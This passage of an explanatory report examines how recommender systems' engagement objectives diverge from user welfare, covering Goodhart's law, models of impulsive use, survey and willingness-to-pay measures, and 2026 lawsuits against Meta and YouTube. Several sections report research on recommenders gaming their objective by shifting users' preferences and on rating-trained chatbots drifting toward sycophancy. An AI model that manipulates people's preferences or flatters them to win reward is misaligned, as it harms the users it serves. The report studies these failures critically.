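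In the causal kind, the proxy and the goal are correlated only because something else affects both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses the length of a chatbot's answers as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a model that predicts people's ratings may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Training the chatbot against that model then produces longer answers that are no better. In the adversarial kind, someone deliberately games the measure, as some Facebook users did when they posted single-character comments to push posts up the feed.

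The damage from the regressional kind depends on how large the rarest errors are. Suppose the quality of posts and the error in their scores both follow bell curves of the same width. A post that scores four points above average is then, on average, two points above average in quality. The top scorers are still good posts, though not as good as they look. But if huge errors are more common than huge differences in quality, most posts at the very top of the ranking will be there because of errors.

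El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on this tail of rare, large errors. Depending on the distribution, pushing the proxy further eventually becomes either useless for the goal or harmful to it, which they call the weak and strong forms of the law. Facebook's uncapped scores for posts had an extreme tail of this kind. It is hard to believe that the highest-scoring posts did people millions of times as much good as an ordinary one, so most of the difference was presumably error.

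### Users with two minds

All of these results assume that a true reward exists, even if nobody can write it down. Platforms usually try to infer it from what people do, assuming that people choose what they want (known as revealed preference). In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show how this assumption can mislead even a platform run solely to make its users happy. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped someone would take them away.

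In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The user sees one item after another, such as videos or posts. If an item grips the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to visit the site in the first place, and takes into account the time that the impulsive self is likely to waste. Four quantities describe the situation:

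- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item grips the impulsive self, which the paper calls "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is interested, which lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item is worth v − W. After that, the user gets nothing from the items but can't leave until one fails to grip the impulsive self. This second phase lasts for p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W. If the user visits at all, the averages are therefore:

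session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

With W set at 1, a platform might see any of these results:

| Content | v | q | p | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Much more moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Padded out | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 2 |

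All four changes lengthen sessions, but only the first makes users better off. A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish more interesting content from padded content, because both keep people for ten items.

If the platform keeps making the original content more moreish, then as *p* approaches five-sixths, sessions approach ten items and welfare approaches zero. Beyond that point, the user's reflective self expects a visit to do more harm than good and stays away. Engagement rises steadily and then drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may explain why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

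Content that grips people may also be better, so moreishness isn't always bad. Suppose that *v* rises with *p*, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. Welfare then rises with engagement at first, from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5. After that it falls, while sessions keep lengthening until they reach about 13.6 items, when welfare is zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the best for users, there are only two possible reasons. Either it is more moreish (harder to stop consuming) than the best content, or it holds people's interest for longer but gives them less per item. A long series of instructional videos does the second if one short video would have been enough, even when nobody watches on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that maximising engagement is nearly the best option for users if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

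If *p* is greater than *q*, users' welfare must eventually fall as sessions get longer, and if *q* is greater, it must eventually rise. Surveys after long and short sessions can therefore help a platform tell which kind it has. The number of visits is also informative, because the reflective self controls it. Bing's choice to measure sessions per user rather than queries makes sense for a similar reason.

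The model assumes that the reflective self is right about what is good for the user. That is plausible for someone who regrets an evening of scrolling, but people can also feel guilty about harmless pleasures, or say in a survey that they want more documentaries than they would enjoy. In the 2023 Twitter audit, users rated the political tweets the algorithm chose for them below those in a chronological feed. This result fits the model but can't confirm it, because the audit didn't measure how moreish the tweets were.

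### Systems that change what people want

Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that users' preferences stay the same. A recommender can change them, and some preferences are easier to satisfy than others. If a site has more videos of one kind, or if people who like that kind click more reliably, a system that maximises long-term engagement can get more of it by shifting users' preferences towards those videos.

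Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated how recommenders change users' tastes. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle and started everyone near 130 degrees. Users whose tastes lay in two other regions chose more predictably, which gave a recommender more engagement. A recommender trained to look ahead pushed users' tastes strongly towards a single spot. One that considered only the next choice did the same, but much more weakly.

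The researchers then scored the items users had chosen in three ways: by users' preferences at the time, by the preferences they had started with, and by the preferences they would have developed if the site had shown them items at random.

| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Starting preferences | Preferences after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers only the next choice | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
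| Looks ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that looked ahead scored highest on users' preferences at the time, which are all that an engagement metric records. The same items had no value under the preferences users started with. The third recommender had somewhat lower engagement but scored much higher on the other two measures, as expected, because its training rewarded all three.

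This showed that the incentive can exist. Carroll and colleagues chose the simulated users so that a recommender would gain by changing them, and they note that real settings may not be like that. They also wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much harmful influence of this kind happens in practice. The 2023 experiment on X showed that switching on a ranked feed can change people's political views and the accounts they follow, but it couldn't show that the engagement objective caused those changes.

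### Compared with what?

To say that a recommender has changed someone's preferences for the worse, researchers need a baseline, and both baselines in Carroll and colleagues' simulation are open to dispute. The first is people's starting preferences, which makes every change count as damage, even learning to enjoy jazz. The second uses random items to approximate having no recommender. But a random selection reflects what the site has most of, and creators may have spent years making what the old ranking rewarded. Carroll and colleagues would have liked to know how tastes would develop if people could take in everything on the site and choose freely, but nobody can observe that. They treat the two baselines as "safe" regions and suggest that a company should investigate when users move far outside them.

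*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy videos. At first, Bob rates each showing at −100. Once converted, he would rate each one at +100. If the system counts Bob's rating at the time of each showing, the first scores −100, the second brings the total to zero, and the total is positive from the third onwards. If it counts only his final opinion, a single showing gives a positive total. If it counts his original opinion, it should never show him the videos.

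Most people would side with the original Bob. But the same numbers could describe a man who hates exercise until a coach gets him to try it, and then many people would side with the later one. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone can't always settle whose judgement should count. They compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in each:

| Whose preferences count | What can go wrong |
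|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to please |
| The person's at the end | The system can ignore every earlier objection |
| The person's at the start | The system may resist legitimate changes of mind |
| Those the person would have had without the system | It gives up on helping people to improve their preferences, and may still influence them badly |
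| The person's at each moment, if they change only as they would have without the system | The system may have to do almost nothing |
| The person's now, ignoring all later effects | It may still reward quick tricks such as clickbait |
| One set that somebody has picked as correct | Somebody has to pick it |
| All the preferences the person could come to have, each of which must favour the system over nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

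Developers of existing systems already make this choice, usually without discussing it. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning come closest to the first row, because they count each click when it happens. Chatbots that learn from people's ratings of finished answers are closer to the second row. Carroll and colleagues see sycophancy as a likely result in these chatbots, because flattery earns a high rating if it wins the rater over by the end.

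Optimizing over a longer period doesn't reliably help. A recommender optimized only for the next click is rewarded for showing clickbait, because the user's later loss of trust doesn't count. If it is optimized over the following months, the loss of trust counts against clickbait, but slowly changing the user's tastes may now increase its reward. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases, that a system has an incentive to change a person's preferences if it can earn more reward on average afterwards and it plans far enough ahead.

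Several of these objectives also require someone to say what would have happened without the system. For a feed, the comparison might be posts in chronological order, posts in random order, or no site at all, and the "natural" Bob would be different in each case. A strict rule against influence would also forbid much of what people want from a tutor or a therapy chatbot, which are meant to change them.

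### How large the gap is

None of these theorems gives the size of the loss in a real product. If news in the earlier example matters only a tenth as much to the user as entertainment, the value is √a + 0.1√b. A system that maximises √a still cuts the news to nothing, as the theorem predicts. But as entertainment goes from 20 minutes to 100, the value nearly doubles, from 5.4 to 10. The final value is within half a percent of the best possible, compared with 29% below the best when the two mattered equally.

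The designer's objective, the system's behaviour and the numbers on the dashboard are identical in both cases. The cases differ only in how much the user misses the news, which the site could learn only from the user. The other models have similar gaps. Nobody can calculate the correlation between a proxy and welfare without some measure of welfare, and how moreish a site's content is can't be inferred from session lengths. The theory is still useful for deciding what to measure. It gives reasons to ask people about long sessions separately from short ones, to recheck a proxy after a system has spent months optimising it, and to look for losses in whatever the objective leaves out.

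## Choosing an objective that tracks welfare more closely

A company that wants to replace a harmful objective has to decide what to aim for instead. Users' welfare is the obvious answer, but philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well, and which feed is best for users can depend on which account the company adopts.

### Three accounts of welfare

Some philosophers think welfare is felt experience, so people are better off the more pleasant and less painful their lives feel. Others think it is the satisfaction of considered preferences, which are what people would want after thinking carefully with good information. Still others list things that are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them, such as knowledge, friendship and health.

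Suppose a site could fill Daniel's feed with comic clips, news of a war in his parents' home country, or advice on managing his high blood pressure. The clips would cheer him up the most. The war news would upset him, but he has thought about it and wants to follow the war closely. The medical advice would do his health the most good, but it bores him and he has decided, knowing the risks, that he'd rather not think about his blood pressure. The clips are best for him if welfare depends on how he feels, the war news if it depends on satisfying his preferences, and the medical advice if it depends on a list of goods in which health ranks high.

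The three accounts of welfare often agree. A feed that leaves Daniel miserable, regretful and misinformed is bad for him on all of them, and a company can fix it without deciding which account is right. But the company can't avoid that question when it decides how much of each kind of post to show him.

### A health score that predicted cost

Changing the target is easiest when the records already contain a better one. American hospitals use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital.

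The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted the cost of their care, a proxy that looked reasonable because sicker people generally need more treatment. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8.

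The repair is to predict illness instead of cost, and the hospital already had diagnoses and blood tests to measure illness. Better predictions of cost wouldn't have helped, because the costs reflected the unequal access. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A company cannot directly measure whether its feed is good for people, so it has to ask them or infer it from their choices.

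### Asking people

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop where academics and staff from seven platforms exchanged information. Platforms survey users about single posts, such as whether a post was worth their time, and about their overall experience or well-being.

Answers to questions about a single post depend heavily on the wording. Workshop participants often got different results when they asked whether a post made the reader angry than when they asked whether it would make people angry. They also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube once dealt with this by offering five options, four of them favourable, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding".

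Questions about well-being are closer to what matters, but changes to a feed's ranking typically shift the answers by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. By the usual statistical standards, an experiment needs about 6,300 responses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05, and about 157,000 to detect one of 0.01. Narrower questions are more sensitive, so a company can get an answer from them sooner. For example, when Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, 2% fewer people reported comparing themselves unfavourably with others, but general well-being didn't change measurably.

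### Paying to stay, and paying for everyone to leave

Economists often prefer to measure what people will give up for a product, because people have less reason to misstate their preferences when their own money is at stake. But rich people can pay more than poor people for the same benefit, and people may pay for something they regret using. Social media adds another problem, which Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues measured with more than 1,000 American college students in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024).

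The researchers asked users of TikTok and Instagram how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. They then asked the same question on the assumption that the other participants at their university were being paid to leave too. Finally, they asked whether students would want all these accounts deactivated, including their own, and what they would pay or need to be paid for that. The choices involved real money. These are the average answers:

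| Offer for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Leave while others stay | Need $55 | Need $47 |
| Leave when the others are paid to leave | Need $39 | Need $37 |
| Have everyone leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

By the first measure, TikTok was worth $55 to its average user. By the last, the average user would have been $24 better off without it. The two fit together if not using TikTok becomes unpleasant when everyone else does:

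payment needed to leave alone = value of using it − value of being left out

Both values on the right are measured relative to a campus without TikTok. Using it is worth −$24, so being left out must be worth −$79, since −24 − (−79) = 55. Students paid to keep TikTok mainly because being the only one without it was worse than using it. When the researchers asked people why they used a platform they wished didn't exist, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

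Students might have wanted everyone to leave only because they disliked technology companies or other people's phone habits. To check, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, which people still valued positively on average even when everyone would lose them. The sample is a weaker point, because the students who agreed to take part in the deactivation study may have been unusually keen to leave. They made up only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram one.

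Willingness to pay would also make a poor objective for a social platform. *Product market traps in social media* (2026) points out that a company can raise demand by making life worse for people who don't use its product. Features that shut out people without an account would do this, and the resulting rise in willingness to pay would count as an improvement.

### Breaks and limits set in advance

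Researchers can also pay people to stop using a platform for a while and measure how their well-being changes. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) cites two of these experiments. Four weeks away from Facebook improved an overall index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, and five weeks away from Facebook or Instagram improved a similar index by about 0.05. An improvement of 0.09 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

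A break removes everything at once, including messages from friends, so it can't show which part of a feed was harmful. It also tests the effect of leaving while everyone else stays. People who leave this way may feel left out, and they may benefit less than if their friends had left too.

Another approach is to let people decide beforehand how much they want to use an app, when they aren't tempted by it. In 2020, Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults and recorded their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some could set a daily time limit for each app, which took effect the next day and blocked the app once they reached it. The feature was optional, but 89% used it, and average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks, which makes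 sense only if they expected to use the apps more than they wanted without it.

The researchers also offered some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, it was still 8% lower than in the control group, a sign that using social media is partly a habit.

Allcott and colleagues use these results and an economic model to estimate that people would spend 31% less time on social media, or 48 fewer minutes a day, if they had no problems with self-control. The effect varied widely. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 for 13%. A company that judged design changes by time spent would reject any that solved these problems, because usage would fall by nearly a third.

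The estimated cost to users is more modest, at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across the United States. Estimates of the total benefit of a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year. People can overuse something and still gain from it. But Bursztyn and colleagues point out that researchers usually estimate the benefit by assuming that everyone else keeps using the platform, so the estimates include what people would pay to avoid being left out.

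Choices made in advance are good evidence of considered preferences, but only if the earlier choice was the wiser one. Someone who sets a 20-minute limit on Sunday may have a good reason to break it on Wednesday, such as a friend in trouble. The experiment also guided people through setting limits that matched the use they said was ideal, and the researchers expect that offering the feature alone would have had less effect.

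### Adding survey answers to the formula

Once a company has a measure it trusts, it can add that measure to its ranking formula. The holiday photo and the provocative political remark scored 0.185 and 0.55 under Twitter's 2023 weights. Suppose the company also predicts the chance that the reader would call each post worth their time, and gets 60% for the photo and 30% for the remark. If this prediction has a weight of 1, the photo scores 0.785 and the remark 0.85, so the remark still ranks first. With a weight of 2, the photo ranks first, with 1.385 to the remark's 1.15.

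Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts. Few users see a survey, so a model has to predict what everyone else would have answered. One platform said its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with people's real answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation. A signal this weak can still help when averaged over many posts, but weighting it very heavily would mostly amplify its errors.

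Leaked documents give some idea of the benefits. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether people were likely to find them worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. In 2022, it tested a model that predicted dislike from signals such as people clicking the X in a post's corner. Inflammatory viral content fell by 8–10%, and more people said posts were worth their time.

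Companies can also lower existing weights. In 2021, Facebook stopped using predicted comments and shares to promote political posts, but kept using them for other posts. Weights can therefore differ by subject, which is useful if a comment on a baby photo usually means something different from a comment on an election.

Many platforms add quality scores, which rate a post regardless of who reads it. The scores may come from human raters, software or simple rules, and they can cover anything from clickbait to medical accuracy. They come closest to the list account of welfare, since a post can be accurate whether or not anyone enjoys it.

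### Hard limits and longer experiments

Enough predicted engagement can outweigh a penalty of any size, as Facebook found with its highest-scoring posts. A hard limit avoids this by excluding posts regardless of their score. A company can set such limits itself, or a court can order them. They work best for things the company can define and detect, such as a banned type of video or notifications after midnight. An optimiser will still favour whatever falls just inside the limit if that earns the most engagement.

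Quality signals often look expensive at first. Cunningham and colleagues give two cases in which the early result was misleading:

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time had recovered after three months, and was higher than without the change |
| Facebook removed some quality signals for a test group | Posts seen up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity lower after two years |

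Companies typically test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. On that schedule, YouTube might have dropped its change and Facebook might have removed its quality signals for everyone. To avoid this, a company can keep a small group of users on the old version for months or years and compare how often they come back with how often everyone else does.

These examples suggest that companies gain at least as much as they lose from some improvements in quality. The evidence comes from leaks and from what companies chose to disclose, so it doesn't show that this is true of most improvements. Workshop participants said that some survey-based signals were associated with higher long-term use, but the paper found no clear public evidence that adding them to the ranking caused the higher use.

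Long-term use is still a proxy for welfare. The students who wanted TikTok gone kept using it, and the habit that Allcott and colleagues measured would raise return visits too. A company that extends its experiments from two weeks to two years will detect changes that drive people away, but not those that keep people returning against their wishes.

### Films, prices and consumer surplus

In a shop, welfare may seem easier to measure because customers pay for what they choose. Economists call the difference between what something is worth to buyers and what they pay for it consumer surplus. Suppose a video service can feature one of two films, each of which costs it $2 to supply:

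| Film | Worth to the viewer | Price | Consumer surplus | Profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $3 | $3 | $1 | $4 |
| B | $5 | $4 | $1 | $2 | $3 |

A service that maximises profit features film B, although film A is better for the viewer and creates more value overall.

Zhang, Ferreira and colleagues (2021), in *Welfare Properties of Profit Maximizing Recommender Systems*, measured how large this conflict is at a telecommunications company that rents films through its television service. For about six months, the company showed more than 600,000 households a new menu with films in random positions, and randomly gave some households a discount. People were less sensitive to price when a film was in the first two positions. Among subscribers to the premium service, a 10% higher price reduced rentals by about 2.3% in those positions, compared with about 3% elsewhere on the menu.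 The company could therefore earn more by putting films with high profit margins in the first two positions.

The researchers used these results to simulate different ways of ordering 15 films. On average, the most profitable order gave viewers 8.44% less surplus than the order that was best for them, and in the worst case it gave them 28.7% less. Switching to the viewers' best order would have cost the company 7.17% of its profit.

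Putting the bestselling, most popular or highest-rated films first gave viewers no more surplus than maximising profit did, nor did matching films to their favourite genre. A company that replaced profit with star ratings might therefore seem more considerate without making its customers better off.

The estimates rest on only 2,238 rentals from the new menu. The difference in price sensitivity came mainly from the first four months, so viewers may have learned not to trust the top positions. Consumer surplus also counts only what people are willing to pay for, so if someone happily pays for a film that keeps them up until three in the morning, the lost sleep isn't counted.

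### Letting users choose

A company could let users pick their own objective instead of choosing one for everyone, but most platforms at the workshop said that no more than a few percent of users use their ranking controls, apart from choosing whom to follow. The default matters far more. According to an internal Meta document, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

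Even people who do choose may not recognise the better system. Schleef (2026), in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, tested this with 284 people who picked from lists of lotteries paying $0, $5 or $10. Schleef first measured each person's attitude to risk. One algorithm then ranked the lotteries by how much that person should value them, while the other also favoured lotteries that were cheap for an imaginary platform to provide. Participants knew only that there were two algorithms, and made ten choices with each.

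People chose lotteries worth an average of $0.70 less with the platform's algorithm than with the better one. They adapted somewhat, taking the top item 21% of the time with the platform's algorithm, compared with 45% with the better one. They took about 18 seconds per choice with either.

Schleef then gave everyone $1, which they could spend on better odds of getting the algorithm they preferred for ten more choices. On average, they paid $0.14 towards the better algorithm, but the amount was almost unrelated to how much it had helped them. Schleef concludes that offering a choice of algorithms may not be enough to protect consumers.

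The prices make this result harder to interpret. Going from even odds to certainty cost $1 but would have raised the average payout by only about $0.35. Anyone who cared only about money and calculated correctly would have paid nothing, so a group of such people would also have shown no link between payment and benefit. People did pay, so they were probably relying on a general impression of the two lists. Choosing between real feeds is likely to be harder, because nobody can look up the expected value of a post.

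### Feeds built from stated values

Another way to involve users is to ask them what values a feed should follow. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports a study of 20 young American adults who used social media for news. Participants first had a minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts to show what they wanted in an ideal feed. They engaged about as much with low-quality posts as with high-quality ones, but gave the high-quality ones significantly more coins.

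The researchers had selected people who engaged with low-quality news despite giving it one coin or none, so the study can't show how common the gap is. Each participant then chose one of three imaginary users (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative) and built a feed for that person from 15 real Facebook posts.

The resulting feeds put trustworthy sources near the top. They resembled an engagement ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did. They also contained about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement ranking, so asking people for their values didn't lead to one-sided feeds. Participants generally found their own feeds more satisfying, though they had just spent time building them and didn't have to keep using them.

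Participants had to make trade-offs that a single score would hide. One hesitated over a post that was accurate but likely to stir up hostility between the parties. Another would include entertainment but not insults. Participants were also designing for an imaginary 18-year-old, and people may recommend balanced news to someone else because they think it is good for that person. Kim and colleagues describe the task as a judgment about what is appropriate in a shared space.

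Four participants produced feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, because they were thinking like a company that wants to keep people on its site. The other two wanted an educational, trustworthy feed but didn't know which news sources were reliable, so a system that copied their choices would also have copied their mistakes.

### Whose answers count

Replacing clicks with survey answers doesn't remove the incentive to game the measure. A system trained to get people to say that a post was worth their time will favour posts that get that answer, including some that merely make readers feel like serious people. OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings is a warning, since those ratings also directly expressed what users liked. As a precaution, the company can keep some survey questions out of both training and launch decisions and use them as an independent check.

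Users can also game some signals. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that people on Twitter reported posts to help their own causes. Random surveys are harder to exploit because nobody can choose when to answer one, but the company running the survey still picks the question. Former Facebook employees have said that Facebook asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. That may have been a sensible way to test a question, but it also let Facebook present its own judgement as its users' opinion.

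Stated preferences also aren't always a better guide to welfare than behaviour. Ranking by them can hide political opponents' posts, as it did in the Twitter audit, and clicks can reveal an interest that someone is embarrassed to admit. When survey answers and clicks disagree, a company has reason to investigate, but it can't assume the survey is right.

Whoever chooses the objective also has to decide whose welfare to include. In the TikTok experiment, users would have paid an average of $24 for everyone on campus to leave TikTok, but the average rose to $43 when the researchers included students who didn't use it. An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. Diet videos, for example, may be harmless to most viewers but dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. For this reason, YouTube researchers have studied how to reduce unhealthy content for the 5% of users who see the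 most of it, rather than for the average user.

In the film simulations, which order is better also depends on whether the company's profit counts. The order that was best for viewers reduced the combined gains of viewers and company by 1.62% compared with the order that was best for both together. In the TikTok experiment, 60% of users would have paid for everyone to leave, but some of the other 40% would have lost something they valued.

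## Who answers for harm from a system that works as designed

If a company keeps using an objective that causes harm, the people harmed may sue. They often can't argue that the system malfunctioned, because it did what the company built it to do. Courts have dealt with this problem in product liability cases for decades, for example when a carmaker puts a fuel tank where an ordinary rear-end crash will rupture it.

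### Manufacturing defects and design defects

The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law many state courts follow, recognises three kinds of product defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million. The maker is liable even if it took every possible care. A design defect is in the design itself, so every item made to that design has it. The third kind is a lack of adequate warnings.

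These categories roughly match the distinction between a bug and designed behaviour. A mistyped field name in the video site's filter departs from what the engineers intended, like a manufacturing defect. But the error is in every copy of the program, and a court might regard the code as the design. If the objective rewards the harm, a claimant can allege only a design defect or a failure to warn.

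A court can identify a manufacturing defect by comparing the product with its design, but it needs another standard to judge the design itself. American courts use two main tests. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. The American Law Institute's 1998 version of the risk-utility test requires the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk. California allows either test. Under its risk-utility test, once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

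### Testing a ranking formula

Ordinary consumers have no expectations about how much weight a recommender gives to a predicted reply, but they may have firm expectations about the results. Few parents would expect an app to introduce their child to a predator. According to the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), a ruling against Meta in New Mexico, an internal Meta document from 2019 reported that 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers" (adults who befriend children to abuse them) belonged to teenagers. A former Meta engineering director testified that the product is very good at connecting people with their interests, whatever those are, which would mean the recommender was working as designed when it suggested those accounts.

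The risk-utility test suits a ranking formula better, because a company can test an alternative design in an experiment. When Facebook stopped counting the angry reaction, users saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active. Someone harmed by the earlier formula could cite this as very strong evidence that a reasonable alternative existed.

Other changes reduce engagement, and a court then has to decide whether they also make the product less useful. Suppose a safer ranking cuts people's use by 20 minutes a day. If they valued all of those minutes, the loss counts against the safer ranking. But Allcott and colleagues found that poor self-control accounts for part of the time people spend on social media, so losing some of those minutes may benefit them.

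The alternative also has to be specific. In the New Mexico case, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan testified that Meta could optimise for educational goals, give more weight to safety and well-being, ask users more often what they value, or measure value over longer periods. These are plausible objectives, but none is a formula with known effects. The judge later called the state's proposals for the algorithms "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable", according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026). Plaintiffs would have a stronger case if they could point to a particular weight and an experiment that changed it, but usually only the company has that information.

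### The Los Angeles verdict

On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and Google's YouTube in the first trial of its kind. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley or KGM, said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health problems. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the jury found that both companies were negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages.

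A negligence claim depends on whether a company took reasonable care, so what its managers knew matters more than in a strict product liability claim, which depends mainly on the product itself. The judge, Carolyn Kuhl, had rejected strict product liability claims in this group of cases in 2023 but allowed negligence claims to proceed. The verdict therefore doesn't establish that a feed is a defective product, although evidence about safer alternatives matters to both kinds of claim.

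The verdict also gives little information about ranking formulas. Kaley's lawyers focused on features such as autoplay, which starts the next video unless the viewer stops it, and argued that such features lead to longer and less intentional use. A video site could remove autoplay and still rank every video by predicted watch time.

In June, Kuhl refused the companies' requests for a new trial, a decision that MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) describes as a refusal to overturn the verdict. Both companies filed notices of appeal in July. YouTube had argued at trial that it is a video-streaming service, not social media. TikTok and Snap, Snapchat's parent company, had settled with Kaley before the trial for undisclosed sums. The outcome could influence thousands of similar lawsuits.

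### New Mexico's two rulings

A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe decided a different kind of claim, in which New Mexico accused Meta of breaking the state's Unfair Practices Act by misleading people about the risks of its platforms. The judge told the jury to count the people under 18 in the state who had used a platform because they weren't properly informed of the risks, or who wouldn't have used it if they had been. The jury found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million.

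That verdict was about what Meta told people, and a company can correct a misleading statement about its feed without changing what the feed optimises. A prosecutor argued that the algorithms' output "is meant to be engagement and time spent for kids", according to PBS's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children*.

The second part of the case dealt more directly with the platforms' objective. In August 2026, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. He found that the "purpose and effect" of the platforms was to optimise engagement, including in ways that harm teenagers. The harm reached the public through schools, hospitals and the police.

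Meta had compared itself to a polluting factory. It argued that a court could order the factory to stop its emissions and repair the damage, but could not close it or obstruct production. Biedscheid accepted the comparison, treating the posts and advertisements as the factory's product, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation as its pollution.

He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treatment. The other measures, according to PPC Land, include hiding like counts by default for users under 18, blocking most of their notifications at night and during school, and limiting them to 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined. Meta has no deadline to introduce the safeguards and has said it will appeal, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*.

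Biedscheid refused to order any change to the recommendation algorithms. He found the state's proposals too vague and thought they would interfere too much with Meta's business. He also thought orders about ranking would probably violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields websites from liability for what their users post. He ordered no changes to infinite scroll or autoplay either. *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes him as saying that rules for features used across the industry "require legislative or executive branch action".

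Meta must therefore pay for harm that the judge traced to its pursuit of engagement, but it may continue that pursuit. The payment gives it little reason to stop, because a fixed sum for existing harm doesn't shrink if the company improves how it ranks content. The risk of similar judgments elsewhere gives it a stronger reason.

### The $17 billion settlement

Several states' claims against Meta went to federal trial in California on 18 August 2026. Eight days later, Meta settled with a coalition of 51 attorneys general. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) puts the payment at up to $17 billion over ten years. The judge entered the consent judgment, a court order on terms both sides accepted, the day they filed it, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*.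 New Mexico did not join the settlement.

The privacy group EPIC says that Meta will pay roughly 30% of the money only if TikTok and YouTube accept matching restrictions and make payments of their own, which leaves about $12 billion guaranteed. California's expected share of $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion is consistent with this, since the lower figure is about 71% of the higher one.

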